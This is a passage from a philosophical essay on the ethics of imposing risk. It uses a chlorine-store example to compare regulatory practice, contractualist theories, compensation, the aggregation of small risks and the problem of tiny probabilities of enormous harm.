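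The chlorine firm can't make much use of this argument, because if it leaves out the valve, the 6 million will go to its owners, not to road safety. Similarly, HSE won't consider whether the money for a railway safety measure would do more good in the National Health Service, since that is for the government to decide. Even if the firm did spend the money on road safety, it would need a strong justification for endangering the residents to help people on distant roads.

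The residents themselves might object to the valve. If it is worth 180 to each of them and costs 600, most would rather have 400 in cash, which would save the firm money and leave them better off by their own standards. This is a good argument for offering the cash if the residents can refuse it and the store meets the limit on disasters, but not for leaving out the valve and paying nothing.

The argument about saving lives elsewhere is much stronger when the public pays for the precaution or depends on the activity. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, which the British government commissioned, argues that ALARP has come to require ever smaller risks at ever greater cost in the nuclear industry. ONR's target for a broadly acceptable radiation dose to people living near a plant in normal operation is 0.02 millisieverts a year. A passenger on a transatlantic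 flight receives about four times as much, and the average person in Britain receives over 100 times as much each year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. Defenders reply that the target only marks the point at which inspectors should stop asking for improvements, but the Taskforce found that companies and regulators treat it as a goal.

The Taskforce also points out that when a nuclear plant doesn't run, Britain burns more gas, which harms people's health. Regulators can't take this into account in individual decisions. Those decisions therefore give very strong protection to residents near a plant but none to people who breathe the fumes from gas-fired power stations, who haven't agreed to that risk either.

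In March 2026 the government accepted the case for reform. According to a law firm's summary, Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the government will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and has asked an expert panel to report on tolerable risk by June 2026. In its *Chancellor letter to nuclear regulators and industry* (2026), the UK government promises to implement the measures by December 2027. If the new rules let decision-makers count the harm from burning gas, they will correct an omission. Only lowering the factor would be harder to defend, because a plant's neighbours would lose protection whether or not anyone else gained it.

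## Check whether the choice can be justified to each person exposed

Counting the harm from burning gas would make regulators' totals more complete, but a person who loses could still ask why the burden should fall on her. Suppose the chlorine firm leaves out the 6 million valve and a leak kills a resident. The firm could correctly tell her family that the valve cost more than it was worth to everyone together. But she received almost none of the savings, and other people's gains don't make up for her death. Many philosophers therefore think that whoever makes the decision must be able to justify the risk to each exposed person separately. They disagree about whether to justify the chance of harm each person faced beforehand or the harm she ends up suffering.

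### How small a chance violates a right?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of killing someone still violates his rights, given that killing him does. If any chance at all did, ordinary life would be impossible, because a driver's brakes may fail and a cook's stove may set fire to the flat next door. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

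A threshold would avoid paralysis, but Nozick doubted that believers in natural rights could find a principled place to put it. A threshold also leaves out how easily the decider could lower the risk. If a yearly risk of death violated someone's rights only above 1 in 100,000, residents facing a risk of 2 in a million would have no complaint, even if the valve were free.

Hansson's presumption against imposing risk has no fixed threshold, since it allows any risk that is part of a fair system of risk-taking, if the system benefits the person exposed. Driving meets this condition for most drivers, because they endanger each other and all gain from being free to drive. The condition is harder to apply to people who gain nothing.

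Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Over a lifetime, falling debris has a 1 in a million chance of hitting each of the ten million people in Jeb's position. One day a piece hits Jeb and he loses an arm.

Hansson's rule would forbid planes to fly over Jeb if the relevant system is air travel, which brings him only danger. But if the system is modern transport as a whole, he may well gain, since planes also carry medicines and spare parts. The rule protects nobody if decision-makers can define the system as broadly as they like. The chlorine firm could claim, for instance, that every resident benefits from living in a country with a chemical industry, but the residents would benefit just as much from an industry that fitted valves. The philosopher Yunmeng Cai, whom Endörfer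 cites, generalizes this reply to say that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available with less risk.

### What impartial people would choose

A firm that can't get everyone's consent might ask what people would accept if they were impartial. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proposed that an impartial person chooses as if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected, and he argued that she would want the highest average well-being. Someone with an equal chance of being any resident or owner would buy the valve, which is worth 1.8 million, at 200,000 but not at 6 million. This kind of hypothetical consent therefore gives the same answers as adding up gains and losses. A resident could object that she never agreed to the bargain and never had a chance of being the owner.

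The philosopher John Rawls thought that adding up gains and losses across people ignores the fact that they are separate people. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he also imagined people who don't know who they will be, but he gave them no probabilities of ending up in each position. He argued that they would choose the arrangement whose worst position is least bad.

Rawls meant this rule for the basic institutions of a society, and it works badly for everyday risks. Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that someone who followed it would take a dull job in New York over an excellent one in Chicago, because the plane to Chicago might crash. The rule also gives the firm no reason to install the valve, because death in a chlorine cloud would be less likely but would still be the worst possible outcome.

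### Objections before and after the event

In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), each person considers a principle from her own position, knowing who she is, and asks whether she could reasonably reject it. She may object only to what the principle does to her, and she can't add other people's objections to her own. Her objection fails if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

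In Scanlon's example, a worker in a television transmitter room is receiving painful electric shocks, and the only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The station should free him however many people are watching, because no viewer loses more than fifteen minutes of football.

When outcomes are uncertain, contractualists have to decide what each person is objecting to. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. One hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains a mine, and one of them is certain to set it off. The only person who can work the mine detector will catch pneumonia if she goes out, but the labourer's injury would be ten times as bad.

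Ex ante contractualists hold that each labourer can object only to a 1 percent chance of injury. That risk is a tenth as bad as certain pneumonia, so the woman with the detector may stay in bed. Ex post contractualists hold that whoever steps on the mine can object to the injury itself, so she must go out.

Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that both the ex post and ex ante versions of contractualism fail. The ex post version would forbid almost every useful large-scale activity, because each eventually kills somebody and no one person's convenience matters as much as a life. The ex ante version multiplies harms by their probabilities, as cost-benefit analysis does, so it may amount to adding up harms and benefits across people. Contractualists can't treat risk as a special case either. Fried points out that even someone who fires a gun at another person's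 head isn't certain to hurt him, because the gun may misfire.

### Frick's three vaccines

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante version. In its example, a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) adds illustrative well-being figures: 10 for a life in full health, 8 for a life with one paralysed leg and 0 for death.

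| | What happens to the children | Expected deaths | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | All survive with one leg paralysed | 0 | 8 |
| Vaccine 2 | Each has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise stays healthy | 1,000 | 9.99 |
| Vaccine 3 | 1,000 identified children with a certain gene die, and the rest stay healthy | 1,000 | 9.99 |

An ex post contractualist chooses Vaccine 1 because a child who dies has a stronger objection than any child with a paralysed leg. Frick ranks Vaccine 2 first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 third.

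His argument starts with a single child, Ann. Her guardian would choose Vaccine 2 because it gives her an expected well-being of 9.99 instead of 8. The same is true of each of the million children. Their interests never conflict, so we can treat the programme as a million separate gambles, each good for the child concerned. Afterwards we could tell every family, including those whose child died, that we did what was best for their child on the evidence we had. If we chose Vaccine 3, we could not say this to the parents of a child with the gene.

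The argument seems to justify too much, because it could also allow a government to pick a few people at random and force them to undergo dangerous medical experiments. Before the draw, everyone might expect to gain, because medicine would improve and each person would probably escape selection. To rule this out, Frick adds a "decomposition test", which breaks a policy into stages and requires that the decider be able to justify each action to everyone at the time of that action. The experiments fail because, after the draw, the researchers can't justify what they are about to do to the people selected. Vaccine 2 passes because nobody ever has to give it to a child who is known to be doomed.

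This partly answers Fried. Frick's ranking differs from that of someone who adds up well-being, who would rank Vaccines 2 and 3 equally and prefer both to Vaccine 1. But Frick can't ignore totals altogether. In another of his cases, a mining company can either rescue a trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money on safety work that would cut 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones, since no other miner's objection compares with Jones's. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average. Frick concedes that his theory then goes too far and that the company should also consider the much greater loss of life.

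Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could use the same principle when their own theory gives bad answers. He also suspects that a theory adds little if it relies on totals whenever it would otherwise give bad answers. He points out that in the original case the chance of two or more later deaths is only about 60 percent, so an ex post contractualist need not abandon Jones either.

### When nobody knows who the victim is

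Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante version gives too much importance to ignorance. He imagines a villain who puts 26 hostages in separate boxes, 25 made of extra-heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. The villain will shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose glass will crack and leave each hostage slightly but permanently disfigured, at a well-being of 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists must save her, because a death is much worse than any one disfigurement.

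Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. If the villain shoots at that box, each hostage's expected well-being is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, it is about 9.52. An ex ante contractualist must therefore let the person in the ordinary box die. With only 19 people behind heavy glass, the answer would reverse, although nobody's injury would be any better or worse. Rüger considers this the kind of adding up contractualists set out to avoid.

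A defender can reply that all 26 hostages would ask for the same thing, so nobody is overruling anyone. That reply is good if the decider can't find out more, but worse if the decider prefers not to know. The chlorine firm could commission a map of the streets that a gas cloud would probably reach, and the map might show that a few families face most of the danger. Frick allows a decider to act without such information only if there are justifiable limits on what the decider should spend to get it. If the map would have been cheap, a firm that didn't commission it couldn't use its ignorance to claim that the risk was thinly spread.

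### Doomed and unlucky victims

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, keeps the ex ante version but doesn't let ignorance of who will be harmed make a risk easier to justify. He asks whether someone's fate is already settled when the decider acts, even if nobody can name that person. He tests his view on a case where a government can avert a catastrophe in two ways. In one, a Florida man named Bob Johnson loses a leg, and in the other, 40 million Californians are put at risk. Steuwer describes four forms of the risk to the Californians. In each, every Californian's chance of dying is 1 in 40 million as far as anyone knows, and the expected number of deaths is one.

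| Case | The danger in California | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | A dust cloud kills the one person with a rare genetic weakness | Certain |
| Wheel | A truly random roulette wheel picks one victim | Certain |
| Guns | Each person faces a separate random gun | 63 percent |
| Gas | A gas may turn toxic and kill everyone | 1 in 40 million |

In Dust, the person with the genetic weakness would certainly die if Bob were spared. She can object to that, so Bob must lose his leg. In the other three cases, no particular Californian faces more than a tiny chance of dying, and anyone who dies is just unlucky, so Steuwer would spare Bob. In Rüger's puzzle, Steuwer's view implies protecting the hostage in the ordinary box whether or not the boxes are opaque.

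Steuwer supports the distinction with a wartime story that its source, Anatol Rapoport, could not confirm. In the story, pilots at an Allied air base in the South Pacific had a 1 in 4 chance of surviving their missions. If half of them had flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return, the other half could have stayed out of danger. Each pilot would have had a 1 in 2 chance of survival before the selection, but the base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks the plan would be just as objectionable if nobody knew which planes carried the extra bombs. That is debatable, since a pilot who wants to live has good reason to prefer a 1 in 2 chance to a 1 in 4 chance.

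His view is also hard to apply. The same vaccine could be acceptable if its side effects occur at random and wrong if they depend on genes, and doctors may not know which is true. Steuwer accepts this and says evidence about the mechanism should affect the decision.

Gas is a problem for ex post contractualists, who need some way to discount objections when harm is possible but not certain. A natural method is to weight the worst-off person's objection by the chance that anyone will be harmed that badly. In Gas, this makes the strongest objection trivial, even though the expected number of deaths is the same as in Wheel.

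The chlorine store is a smaller version of Gas. Without the valve, there is a 2 percent chance over 20 years that 20 people will die together, which amounts to 0.4 expected deaths. If the same expected deaths came from separate accidents that each killed one person, the chance of at least one death would be about 33 percent. An ex post contractualist who discounts in this way would therefore treat the strongest objection to the separate accidents as about 16 times as strong as the strongest objection to the single disaster. HSE does the opposite and sets a special limit on disasters. Its approach seems more sensible, or at least it's hard to see why a resident should have less of a complaint because 19 neighbours would die with her.

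### Living under a risk

Suikkanen tries to save the ex post version by letting people object afterwards to the risks they lived under as well as to the harms they suffered. He borrows an example in which Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith. Smith can object that Jones put him in danger even if the gun doesn't fire, and if it does, he can also object to his death.

For the vaccines, this means comparing two combined objections. A child whom Vaccine 2 fails to protect can object to dying and to having been put at a small risk of death. A child who receives Vaccine 1 can object to a paralysed leg and to a policy that made paralysis certain. If the objection to living under a serious risk is strong enough, the child who receives Vaccine 1 has the stronger combined objection, and we should choose Vaccine 2.

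It is hard to decide how strong that objection is. Suikkanen allows versions of his theory that give it different strengths, so at least one will fit whatever the right answers are. That makes the theory hard to refute but not very useful to someone who doesn't already know the answer. The theory also seems to count the paralysis twice, once as a harm and again as a risk. His idea is more convincing when a risk doesn't turn into harm, because it explains what residents could complain about after 20 years beside an unprotected tank that never leaked.

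### People who may not exist

The firm's residents include people who have yet to move in or be born. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) argues that ex post contractualists should give less weight to the objections of people who may not be there at all. In Gun, someone must point a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person and pull the trigger once. In Box, she must press a button that destroys a closed box, which has a 1 in 6 chance of containing a person. The chance of killing someone is the same in both cases.

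Zameska thinks the agent must choose Box, because contractualists care about justifying actions to actual people. If she fires the gun and the box turns out to be empty, she has endangered a real person for nobody's sake. If she destroys the box, she can always justify her choice to the person in front of the gun and to anyone who was in the box, since that person's claim was no stronger.

One objection is that a person in the box would be as real as the person facing the gun, and would have the same reason to live. The argument also has an alarming result if the box has a 1 in 6 chance of containing 100 people. Zameska accepts that his view still seems to favour destroying the box, even though that means nearly 17 expected deaths instead of a sixth of one. He attributes this to contractualism's ban on adding up different people's claims, and concedes that it might count against contractualism.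 By the same argument, the chlorine firm could move its tank from a town of 100 people to an empty field that will probably become a housing estate, and then claim that nobody there had a full objection.

### One person or a hundred

In Hansson's gas leak, the manager had to accept about nine extra expected deaths to spare the repairman. Closer numbers make it easier to see what each theory implies. Suppose someone must either expose one person to a 0.9 chance of death or expose each of a hundred others to a separate 0.01 chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 for the first option and 1 for the second.

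Suppose the choice is between exposing one person to a 0.9 chance of death and exposing 100 others to a 0.01 chance each. Someone who minimizes expected deaths will expose the one person, because that gives 0.9 expected deaths instead of 1. Harsanyi's impartial chooser, who is equally likely to be any of the 101 people, will do the same, because it lowers their own chance of dying from 0.99 percent to 0.89 percent. An ex ante contractualist, who compares how strongly each person could object to their own risk, will expose the 100, because a 0.9 chance of death is grounds for a far stronger objection than a 0.01 chance.

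Ex post contractualists' answers will depend on how the danger arises. If the risks are separate, the chance that at least one of the hundred dies is about 63 percent, so those who discount harm by its probability will also spread the risk. But if a mine in a field is certain to kill exactly one of the hundred, they will expose the single person, whose death is slightly less than certain. Steuwer would ask whether the mine already lies in a particular labourer's path.

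Spreading the risk seems right at these numbers. It adds only a tenth of an expected death, and we can fairly ask each of the hundred to accept a 1 percent risk so that someone else avoids an almost certain death. If a thousand others each faced that risk, the expected deaths would rise to ten, but no individual's objection would be stronger. A strict ex ante contractualist would therefore still spread the risk, and would need another principle to avoid doing so, as Frick does in the larger mine.

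### When compensation can help

Compensation might make a risk justifiable to someone like Jeb, who gains nothing from it. Endörfer compares two schemes. One pays $500,000 to anyone injured by debris, which he assumes fully makes up for the loss. The other pays 50 cents to everyone under the flight paths and nothing more to those who are injured. A 1 in a million chance of $500,000 is worth 50 cents on average, so a person who goes by expected value has no reason beforehand to prefer the first scheme. If the second paid a dollar, she would prefer it. But if debris then took off Jeb's arm, it would be callous to remind him that he had already received his dollar. Endörfer concludes that ex ante contractualists can't explain why Jeb is owed more.

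They might reply that everyone has a duty to help an injured man. If that duty only requires driving Jeb to hospital, he still can't earn a living or buy an artificial arm. If it requires helping him as much as $500,000 would, ex post contractualists can rely on the same duty, and their theory no longer forbids air travel.

A better reply is that most people dislike risk and would rather have insurance than a dollar. Endörfer answers that a larger advance payment, perhaps $10,000, would change their minds. But paying $10,000 to each of ten million people would cost $100 billion, while paying the ten people likely to be injured would cost $5 million. Contractualists can't easily object to the extra cost, because their view doesn't allow them to add up the small burdens on everyone who contributes, though some adding up seems necessary here.

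Compensation helps ex post contractualists more directly. If payment leaves Jeb no worse off than he would have been without the planes, he has nothing to object to, and the planes may fly. This meets Nozick's standard for full compensation, and it weakens Fried's charge that the ex post version forbids everything. Compensation works well for damaged property and for injuries from which people recover. It may not work even for a lost arm, because some people would not give up an arm for any amount of money.

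Compensation doesn't work for death, because no payment can leave the dead resident no worse off. Damages support her family and give the firm a reason to be careful, but the firm can't use them to justify her death to her. Someone facing a risk of death has to receive her benefit while she is alive, as a wage, a lower rent or a payment that she is free to refuse. If a cheap precaution is available, compensation is a poor substitute, since the firm could have kept the residents safe at little expense.

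### What each view implies for the valve

The original valve costs 200,000, and the protection it gives is worth 180 to each resident.

| View | May the firm leave the valve out? |
|---|---|
| A right against any risk | No, but the valve isn't enough, because some risk remains |
| Hansson's fair system of risks | No, because leaving it out adds danger and brings most residents no benefit |
| Harsanyi's impartial chooser | No, because 1.8 million is more than 200,000 |
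| Rawls's rule, applied to one decision | Yes, because the worst outcome is the same either way |
| Ex ante contractualism (Frick) | No, if more than about 1,100 people share the cost equally |
| Objective version (Steuwer) | The same, unless an existing fault has already doomed someone |
| Ex post contractualism, discounted | No, if at least three people share the cost equally |
| Ex post with objections to risk (Suikkanen) | No, if the objection to living with the risk is strong enough |
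| Ex post without discounting (Zameska) | No, and the store itself is hard to justify |

The conditions about sharing the cost follow from the ban on adding up different people's claims. An ex ante contractualist compares one resident's 180 with one payer's share of the 200,000, which is below 180 only if there are more than 1,111 payers. An ex post contractualist who discounts objections by their probability compares that share with the objection of a resident who dies in a release. The valve makes such a death 1.8 percentage points less likely, which is worth 90,000, so three payers are enough.

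Taken literally, both versions would let a sole owner refuse the valve, because he would lose 200,000 and no single resident has that much at stake. This is hard to believe, since he would be saving money by endangering 10,000 people. Contractualists can reply that losing 200,000 may make little difference to a rich owner's life. They can also point out that Scanlon's test applies to general principles, and that if every chlorine store had to fit a valve, owners could pass the cost on to customers. With 10,000 customers, each would pay 20, or 1 a year, much less than the valve is worth to a resident.

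## Add up small risks across many people and many decisions

A resident of the chlorine town faces a yearly risk of 2 in a million, which few people would worry about. If 1,000 firms each keep an identical store, without a valve, beside a town of 10,000, each resident's risk is still 2 in a million, but there will be about one release and 20 deaths a year on average across the 1,000 towns. A regulator who looked at each town separately and dismissed the risk as negligible would overlook about 400 deaths over 20 years.

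### From one store to a thousand

Let p be the yearly chance of a release at one store. The chance that this store gets through the year safely is 1 − p, here 0.999. If the stores are independent, so that a release at one makes a release at another no more or less likely, the chance that all n stores get through safely is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one release is whatever remains:

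1 − (1 − p)^n.

For 1,000 stores, the chance of at least one release in a year is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 percent. The average is one release a year, but some years have two or more and others have none, so the chance is below 100 percent.

| Number of stores | Average releases per year, no valves | Chance of at least one, no valves | Chance of at least one, with valves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 percent | 0.01 percent |
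| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5 percent | 1 percent |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99 percent | 39 percent |

The same formula applies to a decision-maker who repeatedly takes the same risk, such as a firm that runs a store for many years or an AI company that releases several models a year. It also applies to one person who lives with several hazards. If 50 firms each expose someone to a risk of 2 in a million a year, that person's total risk is about 1 in 10,000 a year. This is HSE's upper limit for members of the public, although each firm is far below it.

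The formula can be badly wrong when risks share a cause. Suppose all 1,000 firms buy their hoses from one supplier, and the only danger is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a bad batch makes every hose burst. The chance of at least one release is then 0.1 percent, but a bad year would bring 1,000 releases and 20,000 deaths. The expected number of deaths is still 20 a year.

Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. Suppose the consultant thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1 in 500 at every store or practically zero at every store. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of at least one release next year is about 43 percent instead of 63. A run of safe years would then be some evidence that all the stores are safe, whereas if everyone already knew that p was 1 in 1,000, the same run would only be luck.

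### Parfit on small chances and small effects

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) lists ignoring very small chances as one of five common mistakes in "moral mathematics". His example is voting. On one estimate, a voter in a large, closely divided state has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. If the better candidate's victory would benefit 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of one vote is twice the average benefit per person. An altruist therefore has reason to vote if twice that average outweighs the burden of voting.

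His other example is a nuclear engineer who ignores every chance of one in a million or less. Suppose each component has a one in a million chance, on any day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. If there are 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each, there are a million chances for such a failure in ten days, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is 63 percent.

Parfit accepts that we can usually ignore a one in a million chance of killing one person. If a life is valued at 5 million, removing that risk is worth only 5, which may not justify the time it takes to think about it. But he would count the same chance if it threatened a million people, or if someone took it a million times, because the large number roughly offsets the small chance.

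He treats small effects in a similar way. In his example, a thousand wounded men lie in the desert with terrible thirst, and a thousand people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart. The water will be shared equally among the men, so each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. If unnoticeable benefits didn't count, nobody would have a reason to add a pint once the cart held a hundred.

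One could object that a man's thirst can't become less painful unless he notices the difference. Parfit replies that the man's thirst would then be just as bad with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, just as bad with 102 as with 101, and so on up to 1,000. A full pint would relieve him no more than a tenth of a pint. Because this is absurd, Parfit concludes that pain can lessen by an amount too small to notice. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that we shouldn't ignore such effects on large numbers of people, but finds Parfit's three main arguments for this view highly questionable.

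That dispute doesn't help the chlorine firm much. Parfit says it is plausible that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but not that a very small chance is no chance. The residents face a small chance of death, which is a perceptible harm.

### Does one contributor make a difference?

A valve protects the town beside it whatever the other 999 firms do, but some precautions seem to work only if many people take them. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) imagines thousands of factories whose chimneys spread a toxin so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. One molecule makes no difference to anyone's health, but together the factories make many people ill. So each owner can apparently say that cleaning up his own factory would help nobody.

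Kagan replies that many such cases have a hidden trigger. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold about 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order. The expected effect of her purchase is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a larger crate makes her less likely to trigger an order but makes the order proportionally larger.

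Suppose 1,000 factories together cause 100 deaths a year, and each could fit a filter for 100,000 a year. If an owner has no special information, his best estimate is that his filter would prevent a tenth of a death a year. That benefit is worth 500,000, so he should fit the filter.

Kagan allows an exception when the customer knows that her purchase won't change the butcher's order. If she knows that exactly 66 other chickens will be sold that day, for instance, she knows the butcher will order two crates whether or not she buys the 67th. The owner could claim the same exception if he knew that the fumes were harmful only above a certain concentration and that the air was far above it. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks such cases are common enough to undermine the argument from expected effects. Shops and suppliers keep spare stock, for example,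 so a customer may have good reason to believe that sales are nowhere near the point where one more would change an order.

This objection is stronger for shopping than for pollution. Ten million people breathing the same air differ in age and health, so at almost any concentration some of them will be close to the point where a little more would make them ill. An owner who claims that his fumes harm nobody should therefore have to produce evidence about how the toxin works, not just point out that his share is small.

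Cases that seem to have no trigger are harder. Kagan, adapting an example of Parfit's, describes a victim wired to a machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. No single switch makes a difference the victim can feel, but all 1,000 together cause agony. Kagan argues that this combination is impossible. The victim says he is in no pain when all the switches are off and in pain when they are all on. If the switches are turned on one at a time, his answer must change at some point, so at least one switch makes a difference he can perceive.

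One reply is that "in pain" is vague. A person looking at a long row of colour samples that runs gradually from red to orange will stop saying "red" at some point, but the sample where she stops need not look any different from the one before. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, maintains that some acts have no chance of making a difference, and that in other cases the chance is so small that it is practically zero.

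If she is right, expected loss can't explain why anyone should leave a switch alone. Parfit's alternative explanation was that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks what makes someone part of the group that does the harm if his own act doesn't affect the harm. Parfit later admitted that the principles he had used to define such groups excluded the acts he wanted to condemn.

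The philosopher Christopher Kutz says that people join in a collective act by intending to do their part. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, replies that pouring a pint of water into a shared cart counts as doing one's part only if it helps. If expressing solidarity were enough, a person could keep their water and hold up a banner. Nefsky thinks an act can help bring about a result without making the difference between one result and another. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that this account fails by Nefsky's own standards.

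An owner can act sensibly without settling this. If his filter might prevent deaths, he should estimate how many and compare that benefit with the filter's cost. If the air is so polluted that one filter would achieve nothing, he has a reason to get the other owners to act, since 1,000 filters would cost 100 million a year and prevent deaths valued at 500 million. Parfit thought that someone in this position should ask whether he belongs to a group that could do better by acting together, and whether he could persuade the group to do so. An owner therefore has a very weak argument if he says his own filter is useless while lobbying against a rule that would require everyone to fit one.

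### Ignoring risks below a fixed level

Nobody can study every possible danger, so a rule of ignoring any risk below a fixed level, often called a *de minimis* level, has an obvious appeal. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, explains that such a rule also appeals to people who believe in absolute duties, because it gives them a way to avoid the paralysis problem.

But a firm can get around the rule by dividing up its project. Suppose the regulator ignores any yearly chance of a release below 1 in 10,000. The chlorine store's chance is 1 in 1,000, but it might come from 20 hoses and joints, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing. If the firm assesses them one at a time, all 20 pass. The firm could also state the store's risk per day, which is only about 1 in 365,000.

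A limit on each resident's risk has the same weakness. HSE considers a yearly risk of death below 1 in a million broadly acceptable, and the store's 2 in a million is above that. If three companies each owned a third of the pipework, each would impose about 0.7 in a million, which is below that level. Risk can be split up this way without dishonesty, because engineers normally assess a plant part by part and officials normally license plants one at a time.

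The regulator could apply the cut-off to a person's total risk from all sources. This prevents splitting, but someone would have to tally the risks in each town, and the regulator would have to decide which firm must reduce its risk when many small hazards add up to a large one. Like any threshold, it would also excuse a firm that left out a free precaution. A cut-off is more defensible as a way to choose which risks to study first than as permission to impose the risks that fall below it.

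### One disaster or many separate deaths

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people will. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so anyone who goes by expected deaths must prefer the second risk. The Encyclopedia considers it reasonable to prefer the first, out of a special concern to avoid disasters. Someone with that preference must regard fifty deaths in one accident as worse than a hundred separate deaths.

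Some disasters may be that bad. A release that killed much of a small town could overwhelm its hospital, close its school and leave children with no surviving relatives. But these are further harms, which the decider can count directly by making L larger. Without them, it is hard to see why a victim's death would be worse because strangers died the same day.

Preferring the first risk as a general policy also leads to more deaths. If 100,000 plants had the first kind of risk, about 100 people a year would die. If they had the second kind, an average of 50 people a year would die. A regulator who chose the first kind for every plant would be accepting twice as many deaths so that they happened one at a time.

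HSE's limit on disasters, as analysts usually extend it, doesn't give a death more weight when it is part of a larger accident. It permits accidents that kill 50 people and accidents that kill 20 at rates that each work out to 0.01 expected deaths a year.

A better argument for being especially careful about disasters is that people learn from small accidents. If 1,000 stores fail independently, the other firms will learn from the first few releases what is wrong with their hoses. If a bad batch makes them all fail at once, nobody gets that warning. Estimates of very rare events are also less reliable because there are few or no past cases to check them against. Both are reasons for the firms to buy hoses from different suppliers, even if the expected number of deaths stays the same.

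### Tiny chances of enormous harm

If the number of people at risk has no limit, Parfit's rule that a large enough number cancels out a small chance can require precautions against far-fetched harms. Suppose someone tells the chlorine firm that a release might somehow lead to the deaths of all 8 billion people alive. At 5 million per life, the loss is 40 million billion, and the threshold probability for a 200,000 valve is 1 in 200 billion. The firm can hardly be that sure the story is false. By this reasoning, it should buy a third valve as well as the second, which wasn't worth its cost when we counted only 20 deaths.

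Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to cause some vast harm by magic if you refuse. However unlikely you think that is, he can always name a harm large enough to make the expected loss from refusing greater than the loss of your wallet.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that the devil offers someone who is certain to live one more year a 99.9 percent chance of ten more years instead. He then keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is less than 1 in 10^21, and it is hard to say what went wrong.

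The paradox applies to harms too. If we start with one certain death and repeatedly multiply the number of deaths by ten while cutting their probability by 0.1%, each step seems to make things worse, so eventually a tiny chance of an astronomical number of deaths seems worse than one certain death. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if it accepts such a conclusion and "timid" if it denies that one of the steps makes things worse. The only other option is to deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

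The simplest timid rule ignores every outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. "A release kills 20 people" might be above the threshold, while each of the thousands of more exact descriptions, giving the hour, the wind and the names of the dead, is below it. Here, a change of wording is enough to cause the splitting problem again.

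A more careful rule avoids this by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, the rule ignores the worst outcomes whose combined probability is below that. But anyone who follows it must prefer a chance slightly below 1 in 100,000 of killing everyone to a chance slightly above 1 in 100,000 of killing one person. The rule also gives full weight to a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a harm of any size, so it only moves the original problem to a slightly higher probability.

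Another way to avoid recklessness is to say that there is a limit to how bad any number of deaths can be. The importance of a new harm then depends on how close the world already is to that limit. If historians discovered that ancient plagues had killed far more people than we thought, a chlorine release today would matter less. Appealing to attitudes to risk doesn't help either. A timid rule about harms requires a strong preference for taking risks, because a cautious person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, which makes a tiny chance of catastrophe count for more.

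Recklessness has serious problems of its own. Suppose a gamble has a 1/2 chance of killing 2 people, a 1/4 chance of killing 4, a 1/8 chance of killing 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one expected death, so the expected number of deaths is infinite. The gamble therefore counts as worse than any finite number of deaths, although it is certain to kill only a finite number. A reckless decider who thinks an infinite harm is barely possible will also sacrifice any finite good to make it slightly less likely.

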